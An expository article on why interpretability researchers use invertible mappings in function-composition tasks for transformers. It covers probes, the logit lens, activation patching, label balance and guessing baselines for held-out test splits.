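# Why invertible mappings are used in function-composition tasks for transformer interpretability

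## Function-composition tasks and the tools for reading a transformer

A function-composition task is a small artificial problem. Researchers train transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on such tasks to study how the trained networks reach their answers. Each prompt contains a starting token and a list of operator tokens. A token is one unit of the network's input or output, here a digit or a letter, and an operator token names a function. The correct answer is the token produced by applying the named functions to the starting token, one after another. In many versions of the task the functions are invertible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs, so anyone who knows the functions can work back from the answer to the starting token.

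Function-composition tasks are used in mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in the field are mostly interested in large language models. The composition task is a small, controlled version of the problem, using networks with a few layers and a vocabulary of perhaps a few dozen tokens.

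### The prompt, the answer and the step in between

In the prompt "4 F G", the operator tokens F and G name two functions, f and g. The correct answer is g(f(4)), the result of applying f to 4 and then g to the output. The value f(4) is called the intermediate result. A prompt with three operator tokens has two intermediate results, and a prompt with four has three.

The prompt doesn't describe f or g, so the network has to learn what each operator token does from training examples. It can do this because the functions stay the same throughout. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) draw a set of functions once and use it for every training and test prompt. Such a set is the task's function library.

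Layouts differ between experiments. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), an early example, gives each function its own token and puts these tokens before the input, which is a run of six tokens. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) put the starting value first and the operators after it, and they use this layout for three tasks. In the first, each operator is a number, and each step multiplies the running value by that number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. The second uses arbitrary lookup tables. In the third, the running value is an entity in a knowledge graph, and each operator is a relation that leads from one entity to the next.

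More importantly, the tasks differ in what the network has to write. *Compositional Capabilities* compares a step-by-step format, in which the network writes each intermediate output before the answer, with a direct format, in which it writes only the answer. In the direct format, f(4) never appears in the text, so researchers look for it inside the network. Liang and colleagues train on the final answer alone and keep the intermediate values for their own analysis, so if f(4) appears in an activation, it does so without having been a training target.

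Liang and Pan's networks stand on different ground in this respect. Each of them also learned, in a second mode, to write out every intermediate value. When Liang and Pan removed this second mode on chains of 31 steps, along with the training term that ties the two modes together, the late intermediate values no longer showed up reliably inside the network. So a reader of such experiments should always check what the training targets were. They do not settle the matter by themselves, however: Liang and colleagues found intermediate values in networks that had seen final answers only. (Those were looped transformers, a variant that runs the same few layers over and over.)

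Researchers use artificial problems because nobody can say what the correct intermediate values are in ordinary text. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) argues that people seldom specify the relations in a sentence or an image precisely enough to define a candidate algorithm to test the network against, so it uses arithmetic instead. Its network receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and returns the digit of N at that position in base B, which is the remainder of ⌊N/B^D⌋ after division by B. For N = 19, B = 2 and D = 1, B^D is 2, the rounded-down quotient is 9 and the digit is 1. The 2 and the 9 are candidate intermediate results, and a researcher can calculate them for any prompt.

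In a composition task, the researcher can look up f(x) in a table for every prompt and compare it with what the network seems to hold at some point inside. The researcher can then test a claim such as "after the second layer, this position holds f(x)" on each prompt and count how often it is right. However, the table does not show that the network computes f(x) on the way to its answer. Four functions on eight tokens allow only 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 different two-step prompts, few enough for a network to memorize the answers.

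### Functions on a finite alphabet

The alphabet of a task is the finite set of tokens that serve as inputs, intermediate results and outputs. A function on the alphabet maps each token to exactly one token in the alphabet. Because every output is also in the alphabet, any function can be applied after any other.

A small alphabet, the tokens 0 to 7, is enough for working through nearly everything that matters here by hand. Four functions on it will serve as the running example:

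| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| r(x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| g(x) | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| h(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The function r adds 1 modulo 8, so 7 wraps around to 0. The tables for f and g are arbitrary shuffles of the eight tokens.

Composition means feeding the output of one function into the next. The notation g∘f means applying f first and g second. The order can change the result. For example, g(f(4)) = g(1) = 2, but f(g(4)) = f(0) = 3.

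A function is injective if it sends different tokens to different tokens. It is surjective if it reaches every token of the alphabet. A function with both properties is a bijection, and it has an inverse, which takes each output back to the input it came from. A bijection from a finite set to itself is also called a permutation. A many-to-one function sends at least two different tokens to the same token, so it has no inverse. In the table, f, r and g are bijections and h is many-to-one.

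A function from a finite alphabet to itself is injective exactly when it is surjective. Suppose the alphabet has N tokens. An injective function sends them to N different outputs, which must make up the whole alphabet, so the function is surjective. Conversely, a surjective function must cover N tokens with N inputs, so no two inputs can share an output. A function that is not a bijection therefore both merges some tokens and misses others. For example, h merges 0, 1, 2 and 3 and never reaches 4, 5, 6 or 7. The alphabet must be finite for this argument to work, because on the whole numbers from 0 upwards, adding 1 is injective but never reaches 0.

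Few functions are bijections. Of the 8⁸ = 16,777,216 functions on eight tokens, 8! = 40,320 are bijections, or about one in 416. A table filled in at random will almost certainly be many-to-one, so researchers who want steps that lose no information have to choose bijections deliberately.

Liang and Pan measure how much a function merges tokens by its image size, the number of different outputs it has. The image size is 8 for f, r and g, and 4 for h. They prove that a chain of bijections is also a bijection, and that a chain containing a many-to-one function can have no more different outputs than the smallest image size among its functions. Once a function maps two tokens to the same output, no later function can separate them. For example, applying h and then g to the eight tokens produces only 6, 2, 7 and 1, although g alone produces all eight.

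The loss can also be measured in bits. A token drawn uniformly from eight carries 3 bits of information. Under Liang and Pan's bound, a function with image size 4 loses at least log₂(8/4) = 1 bit. The actual loss under h is 1.25 bits, a little above the bound, because h distributes its outputs unevenly, sending half of all inputs to 0.

### The example forwards and backwards

In the prompt "4 F G", the function f sends 4 to 1, then g sends 1 to 2, so the answer is 2. Changing the last operator to H gives the prompt "4 F H". The intermediate result is still 1, but h sends 1 to 0, so the answer is 0.

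Working backwards from the answer and the operators recovers the starting token in the first prompt but not in the second. In the first, the output 2 appears only under 1 in the row for g, and the output 1 appears only under 4 in the row for f, so the answer determines both the intermediate result and the starting token. In the second, the output 0 appears under 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the row for h, so any of these could have been the intermediate result. The starting tokens that f sends to them are 2, 4, 6 and 0, so half of the alphabet leads to the same correct answer.

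The remaining map of an intermediate result is the composition of all functions still to be applied to it. In "4 F R G", the values are 4, 1, 2, 7, so the remaining map is r followed by g after the 1, and g alone after the 2. Merging happens when two different intermediate results lead to the same final answer under the remaining map, as 0, 1, 2 and 3 do when the remaining map is h.

Whether the answer determines the intermediate result depends on the functions applied after that result, not on the function that produced it. In "4 H G", the many-to-one function h comes first and sends 4 to 1, then g sends 1 to 2. The intermediate result 1 can still be recovered exactly from the answer 2, but the starting token cannot, because h sends both 4 and 5 to 1.

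### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that change them. In the networks of Liang and colleagues, each vector has 256 entries and the stack has three layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. That pair of layer and position is called a site, and it is where a researcher reads or replaces the activation.

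The successive activations at one token position form what researchers call the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it; they add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the activations after layer $\ell$. The first addition comes from the attention layer, which is the only part that moves information between positions. It gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a small network that processes each position separately with the same weights.

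In "4 F G", the 4 and the F start at different positions. To compute f(4) as a separate step, the network first has to use attention to combine them. An MLP layer can then turn the combination into a vector that represents 1. This account is plausible and consistent with how Barez and colleagues describe the two components, but a given network may compute f(4) differently.

Attention also gives each position access only to itself and to earlier positions, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains. The order of the prompt therefore limits where the model can compute the intermediate result. In "4 F G", it can do so from the position of F onwards. If the operators come first, as in "F G 4", it can do so only at the last position, because no earlier position has access to the 4.

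The layer at which a transformer computes each intermediate result is hard to predict, because the transformer doesn't need a separate layer for each function. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that four layers are enough to compose sixteen permutations, half of them given in the prompt and half stored in the weights. Its construction needs one more layer each time the chain doubles in length. Researchers therefore search all layers and positions for an intermediate result instead of assuming that step two happens in layer two.

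The last layer of the transformer is the output layer, also called the unembedding. It multiplies the last activation by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the running example, the vocabulary consists of the eight digits and the operator tokens, and on "4 F G" a well-trained network gives nearly all the probability to 2.

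### Probe, logit lens and activation patching

Lincroft and colleagues divide interpretability techniques into observational ones, which leave the network's activations unchanged, and interventional ones, which change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Probes and the logit lens are observational, while activation patching is interventional.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen value from the activation at one site. To look for f(x), the researcher runs the network on many prompts, stores the activation at that site each time, and labels it with the true f(x) from the table. The researcher trains the classifier on part of this collection and measures its accuracy on the rest, leaving the transformer unchanged. Each of Liang and Pan's probes is a single matrix that turns an activation of 256 numbers into 50 scores, one for each value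 in their alphabet. They fit a separate probe for each site and each value of interest, using only prompts that the network answered correctly. Guessing would succeed on 2% of the prompts, so an accuracy near 100% means that a rule this simple can extract the value from the activation. Barez and colleagues rely on interventions to determine whether the network uses the value.

The logit lens dispenses with the extra classifier and uses the network's own output layer. Normally that layer receives only the final activation. The researcher applies it to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier site and calculates

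$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) + b_U\big)$$

where LN is the rescaling that the network applies before its output layer and $b_U$ is a constant vector, which many networks lack. The outcome is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who in 2020 decoded the inner activations of the language model GPT-2 this way and found that the predictions moved more or less steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. In a composition task the interesting event is a detour. If the lens on "4 F G" puts 1 at the top at some inner site, and 2 only later, then the intermediate result has appeared on the way to the answer. The lens can show this only because the intermediate result is itself a token of the vocabulary, and only if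 the network stores it in the form that the output layer expects.

Activation patching, or swapping, replaces the activation at a site in one run (the recipient) with the activation from the same site in another run (the donor). Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the usual procedure, which has three runs: a clean run that produces the right answer, a corrupted run with a damaged input, and a patched run that repeats the corrupted run with some activations from the clean run inserted. If the right answer returns, the inserted activations carried information that the network needed. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, moving an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the completion from Rome to Paris.

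In a composition task, the researcher can predict the exact result of a swap. Suppose the recipient is "4 F G", where x, f(x) and g(f(x)) are 4, 1 and 2, and the donor is "5 F G", where they are 5, 6 and 5. If a site holds f(x) and the rest of the network uses it, a swap there should change the answer from 2 to 5. Liang and Pan record how often the prediction differs from the recipient's answer and, separately, how often it matches the donor's. The second figure deserves more weight, because a swap that only damages the computation will also change the answer.

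Liang and colleagues also check whether the recipient's next operator acts on the donor's value. The donor is still "5 F G", and the recipient is "4 F R", whose values are 4, 1, 2. Swapping the activation at the position of F should yield r(6) = 7. Neither run produces 7 on its own, and the donor's activation cannot already contain the answer, because at the position of F the network has no access to the operator that follows.

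## Choosing the functions and the test cases

Before running any probe or swap, a researcher has to fill in the function tables and decide which prompts to keep for testing. Most published composition tasks use bijections. Researchers give different reasons for this choice, and those reasons often have little to do with recovering intermediate results.

### The reasons researchers give

Composition tasks used invertible mappings before anyone gave these tasks to transformers. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained recurrent networks, which read their input one character at a time, to compose lookup tables. Each table was an arbitrary bijection on the eight three-bit strings, 000 to 111. They wanted each step to require only rote memory, so that any difficulty would come from composing the steps. They stress that inputs and outputs come from the same set,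 so any output is a valid input for the next table and chains can be any length. They give no separate reason for making the tables bijective. Their networks had to write out the intermediate string before the final one, so the researchers were not searching for a hidden intermediate result.

Five years later, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* gave an algebraic reason. Its functions act on a sequence of six tokens. One family replaces each token using a bijection on the ten-token vocabulary, and the other rearranges the six positions. Each family is a group under composition, meaning that it contains the identity function, an inverse for every member, and the composition of any two members. The paper gives the last of these properties as the benefit.

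That benefit doesn't require inverses, because the set of all functions on an alphabet, including many-to-one functions, is also closed under composition. Bijections add a guarantee that different starting tokens give different outputs, however long the chain. In the running example, the many-to-one function h sends every token to 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it sends all four of those to 0. The answer to "x H H" is therefore 0 for every x, and a network can give it without reading the starting token.

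In the same experiments, putting the identity function in one of the prompt's five operator slots shortened the chain without changing the layout. If each slot can hold one of four functions or the identity, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 compositions. If each slot can hold any of the 21 functions, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, a more recent paper, has other motives for using permutations. It compares its mix of permutations, some listed in the prompt and some stored in the weights, to a question about football. If the prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, working out when John plays also requires the stored fact that a quarterback plays football. The stored permutations also make it possible to prove how hard the task is to learn. With k permutations of each sort and only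 full-length training examples, statistical query learners (a broad class of methods often used as a stand-in for gradient descent) need either a number of examples or a running time that grows exponentially with k. If the training data also includes shorter chains, the task can be learned with a number of examples and a running time that are polynomial in k and the size of the alphabet. Both motives concern learning, and the result about shorter chains is useful to anyone choosing training prompts for long chains.

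Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, chose permutations "since they admit an exact matrix representation". They write token j as a vector $e_j$ with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. A permutation σ then becomes a matrix O(σ) with

$$O(\sigma)\,e_j = e_{\sigma(j)}$$

Forner and colleagues' simplified one-block transformer has one learnable matrix per operator, and training should align each matrix with the correct permutation matrix. The many-to-one function h also has an exact matrix, with $e_0$ in each of its first four columns, so this reason would not rule it out. The researchers were choosing between permutations and more general group elements, not between permutations and many-to-one functions. Bijectivity matters later in their derivation, where they need averages over the states at every step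 of the chain. They can replace these with averages over the operators and the starting token because composing permutations preserves the relevant statistics.

Liang and colleagues connect bijections to intermediate results. In their lookup-table task, they set the share of tables in the library that are random permutations, and the rest are random many-to-one functions. They call a library of only permutations an "information-preserving control". If a network trained on such a library doesn't seem to hold an intermediate result, the reason can't be that the later functions made the exact value irrelevant. Liang and colleagues caution that the network may still store the value in some private code or spread it over several positions.

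The arithmetic task can also use invertible or non-invertible functions, depending on the multiplier m and the modulus M. Multiplying by m, adding 1 and taking the remainder modulo M is a bijection on the tokens 0 to M − 1 exactly when m and M share no factor greater than 1. For M = 8 and m = 3, the tokens 0 to 7 go to 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 0, 3 and 6. For m = 2, they go to 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 and 7, so every output occurs twice. If M is prime, every multiplier from 1 to M − 1 gives a bijection.

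Whatever the reason, a bijective library is a deliberate choice. A random table on eight tokens is rarely a bijection, and the chance that eight such tables are all bijections is about one in 10²¹. On 16 tokens, the smaller of the two alphabet sizes that Liang and colleagues use, a random table is a bijection about once in 880,000 draws.

### What many-to-one functions also provide

Some advantages of the task don't depend on using bijections. For example, looking up f(x) for a probe label only requires f to be deterministic, meaning that it always maps the same token to the same output. The function h is also deterministic, although it isn't invertible. The label for both "4 H G" and "5 H G" is 1, which is unambiguous even though it doesn't reveal the starting token.

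A deterministic task gives each input a single correct output to use in training and probing. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which followed up the lookup-table work, also tested networks on a rewriting task that lacks this property. The network replaces each input symbol with three output symbols, each of which can take 16 values. Many outputs are valid for the same input, but the training data contain a particular one, so the training objective treats other valid outputs as partly wrong. Anyone fitting a probe to such a task would face the same difficulty, because the input does not determine which output the label should be.

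The inputs and outputs of h also share an alphabet, which chaining and the logit lens both depend on. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* gives another reason for sharing an alphabet, which is that a language model's inputs and outputs generally come from the same domain.

An invertible mapping can use different symbols for its inputs and outputs. For example, a table that maps the digits 0 to 7 to the letters A to H loses no information, but f cannot take the table's outputs as inputs because it has no entries for letters. A researcher who wants both invertibility and a shared alphabet therefore needs to specify both.

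### What invertibility adds

Bijections map different inputs to different outputs. If a network answers "x F G" correctly for all eight starting tokens, it must keep the eight intermediate results distinct, because each leads to a different answer. It does not have to do this when H is the last operator. The function f sends the even tokens 0, 2, 4 and 6 to 3, 0, 1 and 2, and h sends all four of those results to 0. A network could therefore answer 0 to "x F H" whenever x is even, without computing f(x). A researcher who looked for f(4) might then fail to find it because the task did not require the network to compute it.

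Invertibility also lets anyone who knows the operators recover the intermediate result from the answer, but it makes probing awkward. Given the operators, the starting token, the intermediate result and the answer each determine the other two, so a site that holds one of them contains, in some form, much of what a probe needs to predict the others.

Invertible functions also keep the labels balanced. If the starting token X is equally likely to be any of N tokens, then

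$$P\big(f(X) = y\big) = \frac{\text{number of tokens that } f \text{ sends to } y}{N}$$

This equals 1/N for every y exactly when f sends one token to each y, that is, when f is a bijection. The next function then also receives a uniform input, and so does every function after it. The running example shows what happens otherwise:

| Functions applied to a uniform starting token | Values and their shares | Success of always guessing the commonest value |
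|---|---|---|
| f | all eight tokens, 12.5% each | 12.5% |
| f, then g | all eight tokens, 12.5% each | 12.5% |
| h | 0: 50%; 1: 25%; 2 and 3: 12.5% each | 50% |
| h, then f | 3: 50%; 5: 25%; 0 and 7: 12.5% each | 50% |
| h, then h | 0: 100% | 100% |

A probe that predicts h(x) with 50% accuracy may have learned only to answer 0 every time. For f(x), the same accuracy would be four times the guessing rate. The row after h has the same shares as the h row, because a bijection applied after h renames the values without changing how often each one occurs.

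Long chains make the imbalance worse. If a researcher fills in a new random table on eight tokens for each step, two different tokens have a 1/8 chance of merging at that step. The chance that they are still different after ten steps is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. The late intermediate results therefore take only a few values, and a probe can reach a high score without being able to identify most of the eight tokens.

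Label balance depends on the prompts as well as the functions. If f(4) = 1 and half of all prompts start with 4, then half of all values of f(x) are 1, even though f is a bijection. Filtering can also unbalance the labels. Liang and Pan's rule of probing only correctly answered prompts is sensible, but if the errors cluster on certain values, those values become rare in the probe's data. A quick count of the labels after all filtering shows whether they are still balanced.

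Only bijections keep all eight tokens equally common, but a carefully chosen many-to-one function can also give balanced labels over fewer tokens. For example, halving and rounding down sends two tokens to each of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each of these labels occurs 25% of the time and the other four tokens never appear after this step.

Finally, a bijection gives each target value exactly one starting token, which makes swaps easier to prepare. To get a donor whose intermediate result is 6 after F, the researcher reads the table for f backwards and starts from 5. If every function is a bijection, every value is available after every operator. But h is not a bijection and never outputs 6, so no donor has an intermediate result of 6 after H.

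A drawback of invertible functions is that the starting token and the intermediate result always change together. To test whether a site holds f(4) = 1 or merely a trace of the token 4, a researcher would benefit from two prompts with the same operators and intermediate result but different starting tokens. Such pairs exist for h, where "4 H G" and "5 H G" both pass through 1, but they can't exist for f. The closest substitute changes the operator, as in "4 F G" and "0 R G", which both pass through 1 and end at 2. However, any difference between the activations in those two runs could come from the operator instead of the starting token.

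### Guessing by exclusion

Bijections also create a problem for the test set. In their main experiment, Liška and colleagues drew eight tables and trained the networks on these and on all 64 ordered pairs. For each pair they withheld two of the eight starting strings, which gave 128 test items. A network that had learned to compose should answer these easily because it has seen every entry of both tables. But because the mappings are bijections, a network could also infer a good deal about the two withheld answers from the six training examples for the same pair.

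In the running example, g∘f maps the tokens 0 through 7 to 1, 3, 6, 4, 2, 5, 7 and 0, in that order. If a researcher withholds the starting tokens 4 and 5, the training prompts for F G have the answers 1, 3, 6, 4, 7 and 0. Because g∘f is a bijection, the two remaining answers must be 2 and 5. A network that rules out the used answers and picks one of the other two will be right half the time without computing f(4), compared with 12.5% for guessing among all eight tokens.

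If m starting tokens are withheld per composition, a model can answer correctly 1/m of the time by guessing among the unused answers. With four withheld, that rate is 25%. Withholding only one makes the test worthless, because the single unused answer must be correct.

Many-to-one functions don't allow this inference, but they allow a different shortcut. For "x F H", the six training answers are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 1, and the two withheld answers are 0 and 2. Any answer may occur again, so a network can't rule any out. But if it always gives the most common training answer, 0, it gets one of the two test items right, which in this example is again 50%.

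The 50,000 networks that Liška and colleagues trained on lookup-table tasks averaged 19.6% accuracy on the withheld inputs. Each network had to write both the intermediate and the final string. A network that guessed both strings by exclusion would score 25%, and one that looked up the intermediate string correctly and guessed only the final one would score 50%. The average is below both scores, so it can't show by itself that a typical network had begun to compose.

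The three baselines do not settle the question because none of them measures exclusion. Two produce random characters or random bits. (The reported score for six random bits is 0.01%, although the chance of matching six given bits is one in 64, or about 1.6%.) The third, which scores 4.56%, uses networks trained on prompts whose operator codes have no consistent relation to the tables. These networks cannot tell which answers belong to which composition, so they can't rule any out.

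About 0.75% of the 50,000 runs scored above 90%. A network that only excludes used answers has two final strings left for the two withheld inputs. It can assign them in two ways, so on each pair of tables it gets both inputs right or both wrong. To score above 90%, it would have to get at least 58 of the 64 pairs right. If each pair is an independent coin flip, the probability of that is about five in a trillion, so the few hundred networks that scored this high must have learned a better method than exclusion.

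### Do transformers learn to eliminate answers?

There is good evidence that transformers can rule out answers that have already been used, at least when those answers appear in the prompt. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on lists of facts such as "ab = c". The letters stand for elements of a group, and their meanings change from prompt to prompt, so the network can't store the answers in its weights. Multiplying by a fixed element of a group is a bijection, so if the prompt contains "xb = g", then g cannot be the answer to "xy =" for any y other than b. The lookup-table split calls for the same inference.

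Todd and colleagues tested for elimination using prompts that contain the facts it requires but neither the queried fact nor its mirror image, "yx". The network answered 97% of these prompts correctly with 50 facts in the prompt and 92% with 100.

Accuracy alone would not show which method the network uses, so they also intervened on its activations. They looked for a small set of directions in the output of the last attention layer that carried the list of ruled-out elements. Then they transferred the activation along those directions from a donor prompt to a recipient prompt. If the directions carry the list, the network's answer should change to the one given by ruling out the donor's elements from the recipient's candidates. The answer changed as predicted with high accuracy. The same kind of test on a second set of directions, for the candidates themselves, succeeded in 99.8% of cases.

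This network also learned elimination more easily than chaining. On prompts that it could solve by combining several facts in sequence, it scored only 60.2% with 50 facts and 56.5% with 100, and this skill was the last to improve during training. Success on withheld inputs therefore does not prove composition, because when a task can be solved either way, the network may well use elimination first.

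It is less certain that findings from these prompts apply to a function library. In the algebra task, attention can collect the used answers from the text. The prompt "4 F G" contains no used answers, so the network would need to have already stored in its weights which answers belong to F G, and then avoid them.

Ordinary training may even have the opposite effect. With 4 and 5 withheld, the answers 2 and 5 never follow F G in the training data. A network that had only learned which answers are common after F G would give these two a very low probability and score close to zero on the withheld prompts. A network that doesn't compose could therefore score anywhere between 0% and 50%, depending on how it chooses among the answers, so the usual guessing rate of 12.5% is a poor baseline for this split.

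### Checking a split before training

The simplest fix is to withhold whole compositions. If the network never trains on F followed by G, it has seen none of that composition's eight answers, so it can't find one by elimination. Hupkes and colleagues added this condition to the lookup-table task by removing eight pairs of tables from training. They also added a harder condition, in which two tables appear in training on their own but never in a pair.

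The ordinary recurrent networks never averaged above 30% on the withheld data. Networks that received extra training on where to direct their attention were nearly perfect on withheld inputs and did well on withheld pairs, with slightly lower scores on tables that had never appeared in a pair during training.

Withholding pairs also tests whether a network has learned what F means next to an unfamiliar operator, which withholding inputs cannot test. Liška and colleagues concluded that even their successful networks seemed to treat a pair of operator codes as one indivisible name, and those networks did not generalize well to new pairs. Such a network can still pass a test on withheld inputs. Withholding pairs is the more important test for a researcher who hopes to find a reusable computation of f inside the network.

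Withheld pairs need a separate check because two different prompts can describe the same function. If R adds 1 modulo 8 and another operator S adds 3, then "x R S" and "x S R" always have the same answer, so training on one reveals the answers to the other. In the network that Todd and colleagues studied, one attention head uses this kind of symmetry by copying the answer from the mirror-image fact when the exact fact is missing. If the library contains a function and its inverse, applying both in a row returns the starting token, and the network only has to copy it. Such coincidences are rare with arbitrary shuffles but common in a library built from a small group. A short program can compare the table of every withheld composition with the tables of all the trained ones.

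Individual prompts can be uninformative too. On "5 F G" the values are 5, 6 and 5, so the answer equals the starting token, and a network that copies its input gets it right. A random permutation leaves one token unchanged on average, so with an alphabet of eight, this happens on average for one prompt in eight. Two operators can also map a token to the same value, even though each is a bijection. Both f and r send 5 to 6, so a prompt that starts with 5 can't show which of the two the network applied. When Liang and colleagues score their swaps, they exclude cases where the predicted new value equals the original.

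Before training, it also helps to calculate how simple guessing rules would score on the exact split. One rule should exclude answers already used, and another should give the most common answer for the operators in the prompt. A third could use only the last operator and the starting token. The network's accuracy then has to beat the best of these. For the two-of-eight split, the best rule gets at least 50% of final answers right, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

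An experiment also needs more than one trained network. Liška and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from one of their most successful sets of initial weights and 1,000 from one of the worst, and both groups succeeded about equally often. They concluded that the random order of the training examples decided the outcome. For their final comparison, Hupkes and colleagues drew four new sets of training and test data and trained two networks of each type on each set. Redrawing the tables also guards against a library that happens to be easy, such as one in which f sends every even token to a value that h turns into 0.

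## Probing for the intermediate result

Once a network answers held-out prompts correctly, a researcher can look for f(x) inside it. The simplest tool is a probe, but high probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network computes f(x). The tokens in the prompt determine f(x), so a probe can sometimes learn to compute it from them even if the network does not.

### Fitting and testing the probe

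In "4 F G", the sites to try first are the layers at the position of F. A linear probe for one of these sites consists of a matrix W and a vector c. For an activation v,

$$s = Wv + c$$

gives one score for each token in the alphabet. The probe predicts the token with the highest score.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fitted such probes at every layer of transformers that compose permutations, and tested them on separate sequences. They first predicted the probes' accuracy under different algorithms. If a network applied one permutation per layer, the share of running results that a probe can read would grow in proportion to the number of layers. If it combined neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, the share would double with each layer. They found no evidence of the one-at-a-time method. However, the networks were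 trained to output the running result after every permutation, so the probed values were also training targets.

Holding out test prompts takes some care when the alphabet is small. The activation at F does not depend on later tokens, so it is the same in "4 F G", "4 F R" and "4 F H". If one of these prompts is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe is tested on a vector it was trained on and can score correctly by memorizing the label. The researcher should therefore withhold every prompt that begins with "4 F" from training.

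This split can't work with a single bijection. Under f, only 4 leads to 1, so holding out "4 F" removes every training example with the label 1. The split can work under the many-to-one function h, because "5 H" has the same label as "4 H". It also works with several bijections in the data, since "0 R" and "3 G" both give 1. If a probe trained on those two correctly predicts 1 after "4 F", it is using something that the three cases share.

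*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, names the two kinds of success. A value is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on new data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, after the researcher changes the parts of the input that determine the value. In a composition task, the researcher could do this by pairing a familiar starting token with a different operator.

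### When the probe reads only the starting token

Suppose that every prompt in the probe's data begins with "x F", and that the network has only copied x to the site. It stores x as the one-hot vector $e_x$ that Forner and colleagues use for a token. The permutation matrix of f turns $e_x$ into $e_{f(x)}$. A linear probe that uses this matrix therefore contains the table for f and predicts f(x) perfectly, even though the network has not computed f(x).

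Many-to-one functions have the same problem, since h also has an exact matrix. The false positive arises whether or not the function is invertible, because the label depends only on the starting token.

The code doesn't have to be one-hot either. A linear probe can assign any labels to eight vectors if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and eight vectors with 256 entries each nearly always are. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. When the alphabet has only eight tokens, a linear probe is expressive enough.

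### A sign that only many-to-one functions give

A second probe, trained to predict x at the same sites, can provide indirect evidence. After H, the differences between 0, 1, 2 and 3 no longer affect the answer. If the network keeps only h(x), even the best probe can predict x correctly for only one starting token per output, or 4 of the 8. If accuracy for x falls from 100% to about 50% between two layers while accuracy for h(x) stays at 100%, this suggests that the network has applied H and discarded the other information about x.

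With a fixed bijection, this sign can't appear. Each value of f(x) comes from exactly one starting token, so any code that determines f(x) also determines x. Both probes have to sort the activations into the same eight groups, under different labels. Reordering the rows of one probe's matrix therefore gives a probe for the other variable with the same accuracy.

The input x often remains readable after a many-to-one step too, so using bijections is less of a disadvantage here than it might seem. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so x stays there unless some layer writes a vector that cancels it. For example, a network could compute h(4) for a many-to-one h while 4 remains readable.

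Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, encountered this problem with transformers for databases. They probed for properties such as which table a cell belongs to. Probes were already at or near their maximum accuracy in a randomly initialized network, and training the network improved accuracy by less than 0.014. They attribute this to the residual architecture and to some of the properties following directly from the input. They recommend probing for values that the network can obtain only by combining information from different places.

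A probe may also be able to read an input because the network needs it for the next step. In Liang and Pan's two-step networks, a probe at the answer position assigns a probability of about 0.85 to the last input number. According to Liang and Pan, the network combines that number with the intermediate result at this position.

### Varying the operator token

The remedy is to train one probe on examples from several operators. The correct label is then 1 after "4 F", 5 after "4 R" and 0 after "4 G", so a probe can't always predict the label correctly from the 4 alone.

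A probe with access only to the starting token x can still do better than chance. With k equally likely functions, x has at most k possible results, so guessing the most common one is right at least 1/k of the time. For five functions on ten tokens, the baseline is at least 20%, compared with 10% for guessing a token at random. It is exactly 20% only if the five functions send each token to five different values. Five random permutations do this for a given token only about 30% of the time, and the best guess from x alone is right about 36% of the time on average.

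Unequal label frequencies can also raise the baseline. In Liang and Pan's task, the first step multiplies two numbers, adds 1 and takes the remainder modulo 50. If both numbers are uniformly distributed, 7.8% of the results are 1, so always answering 1 is more accurate than random guessing, which is right 2% of the time. Their probes assigned nearly all the probability to the correct value, so the higher baseline doesn't undermine their finding.

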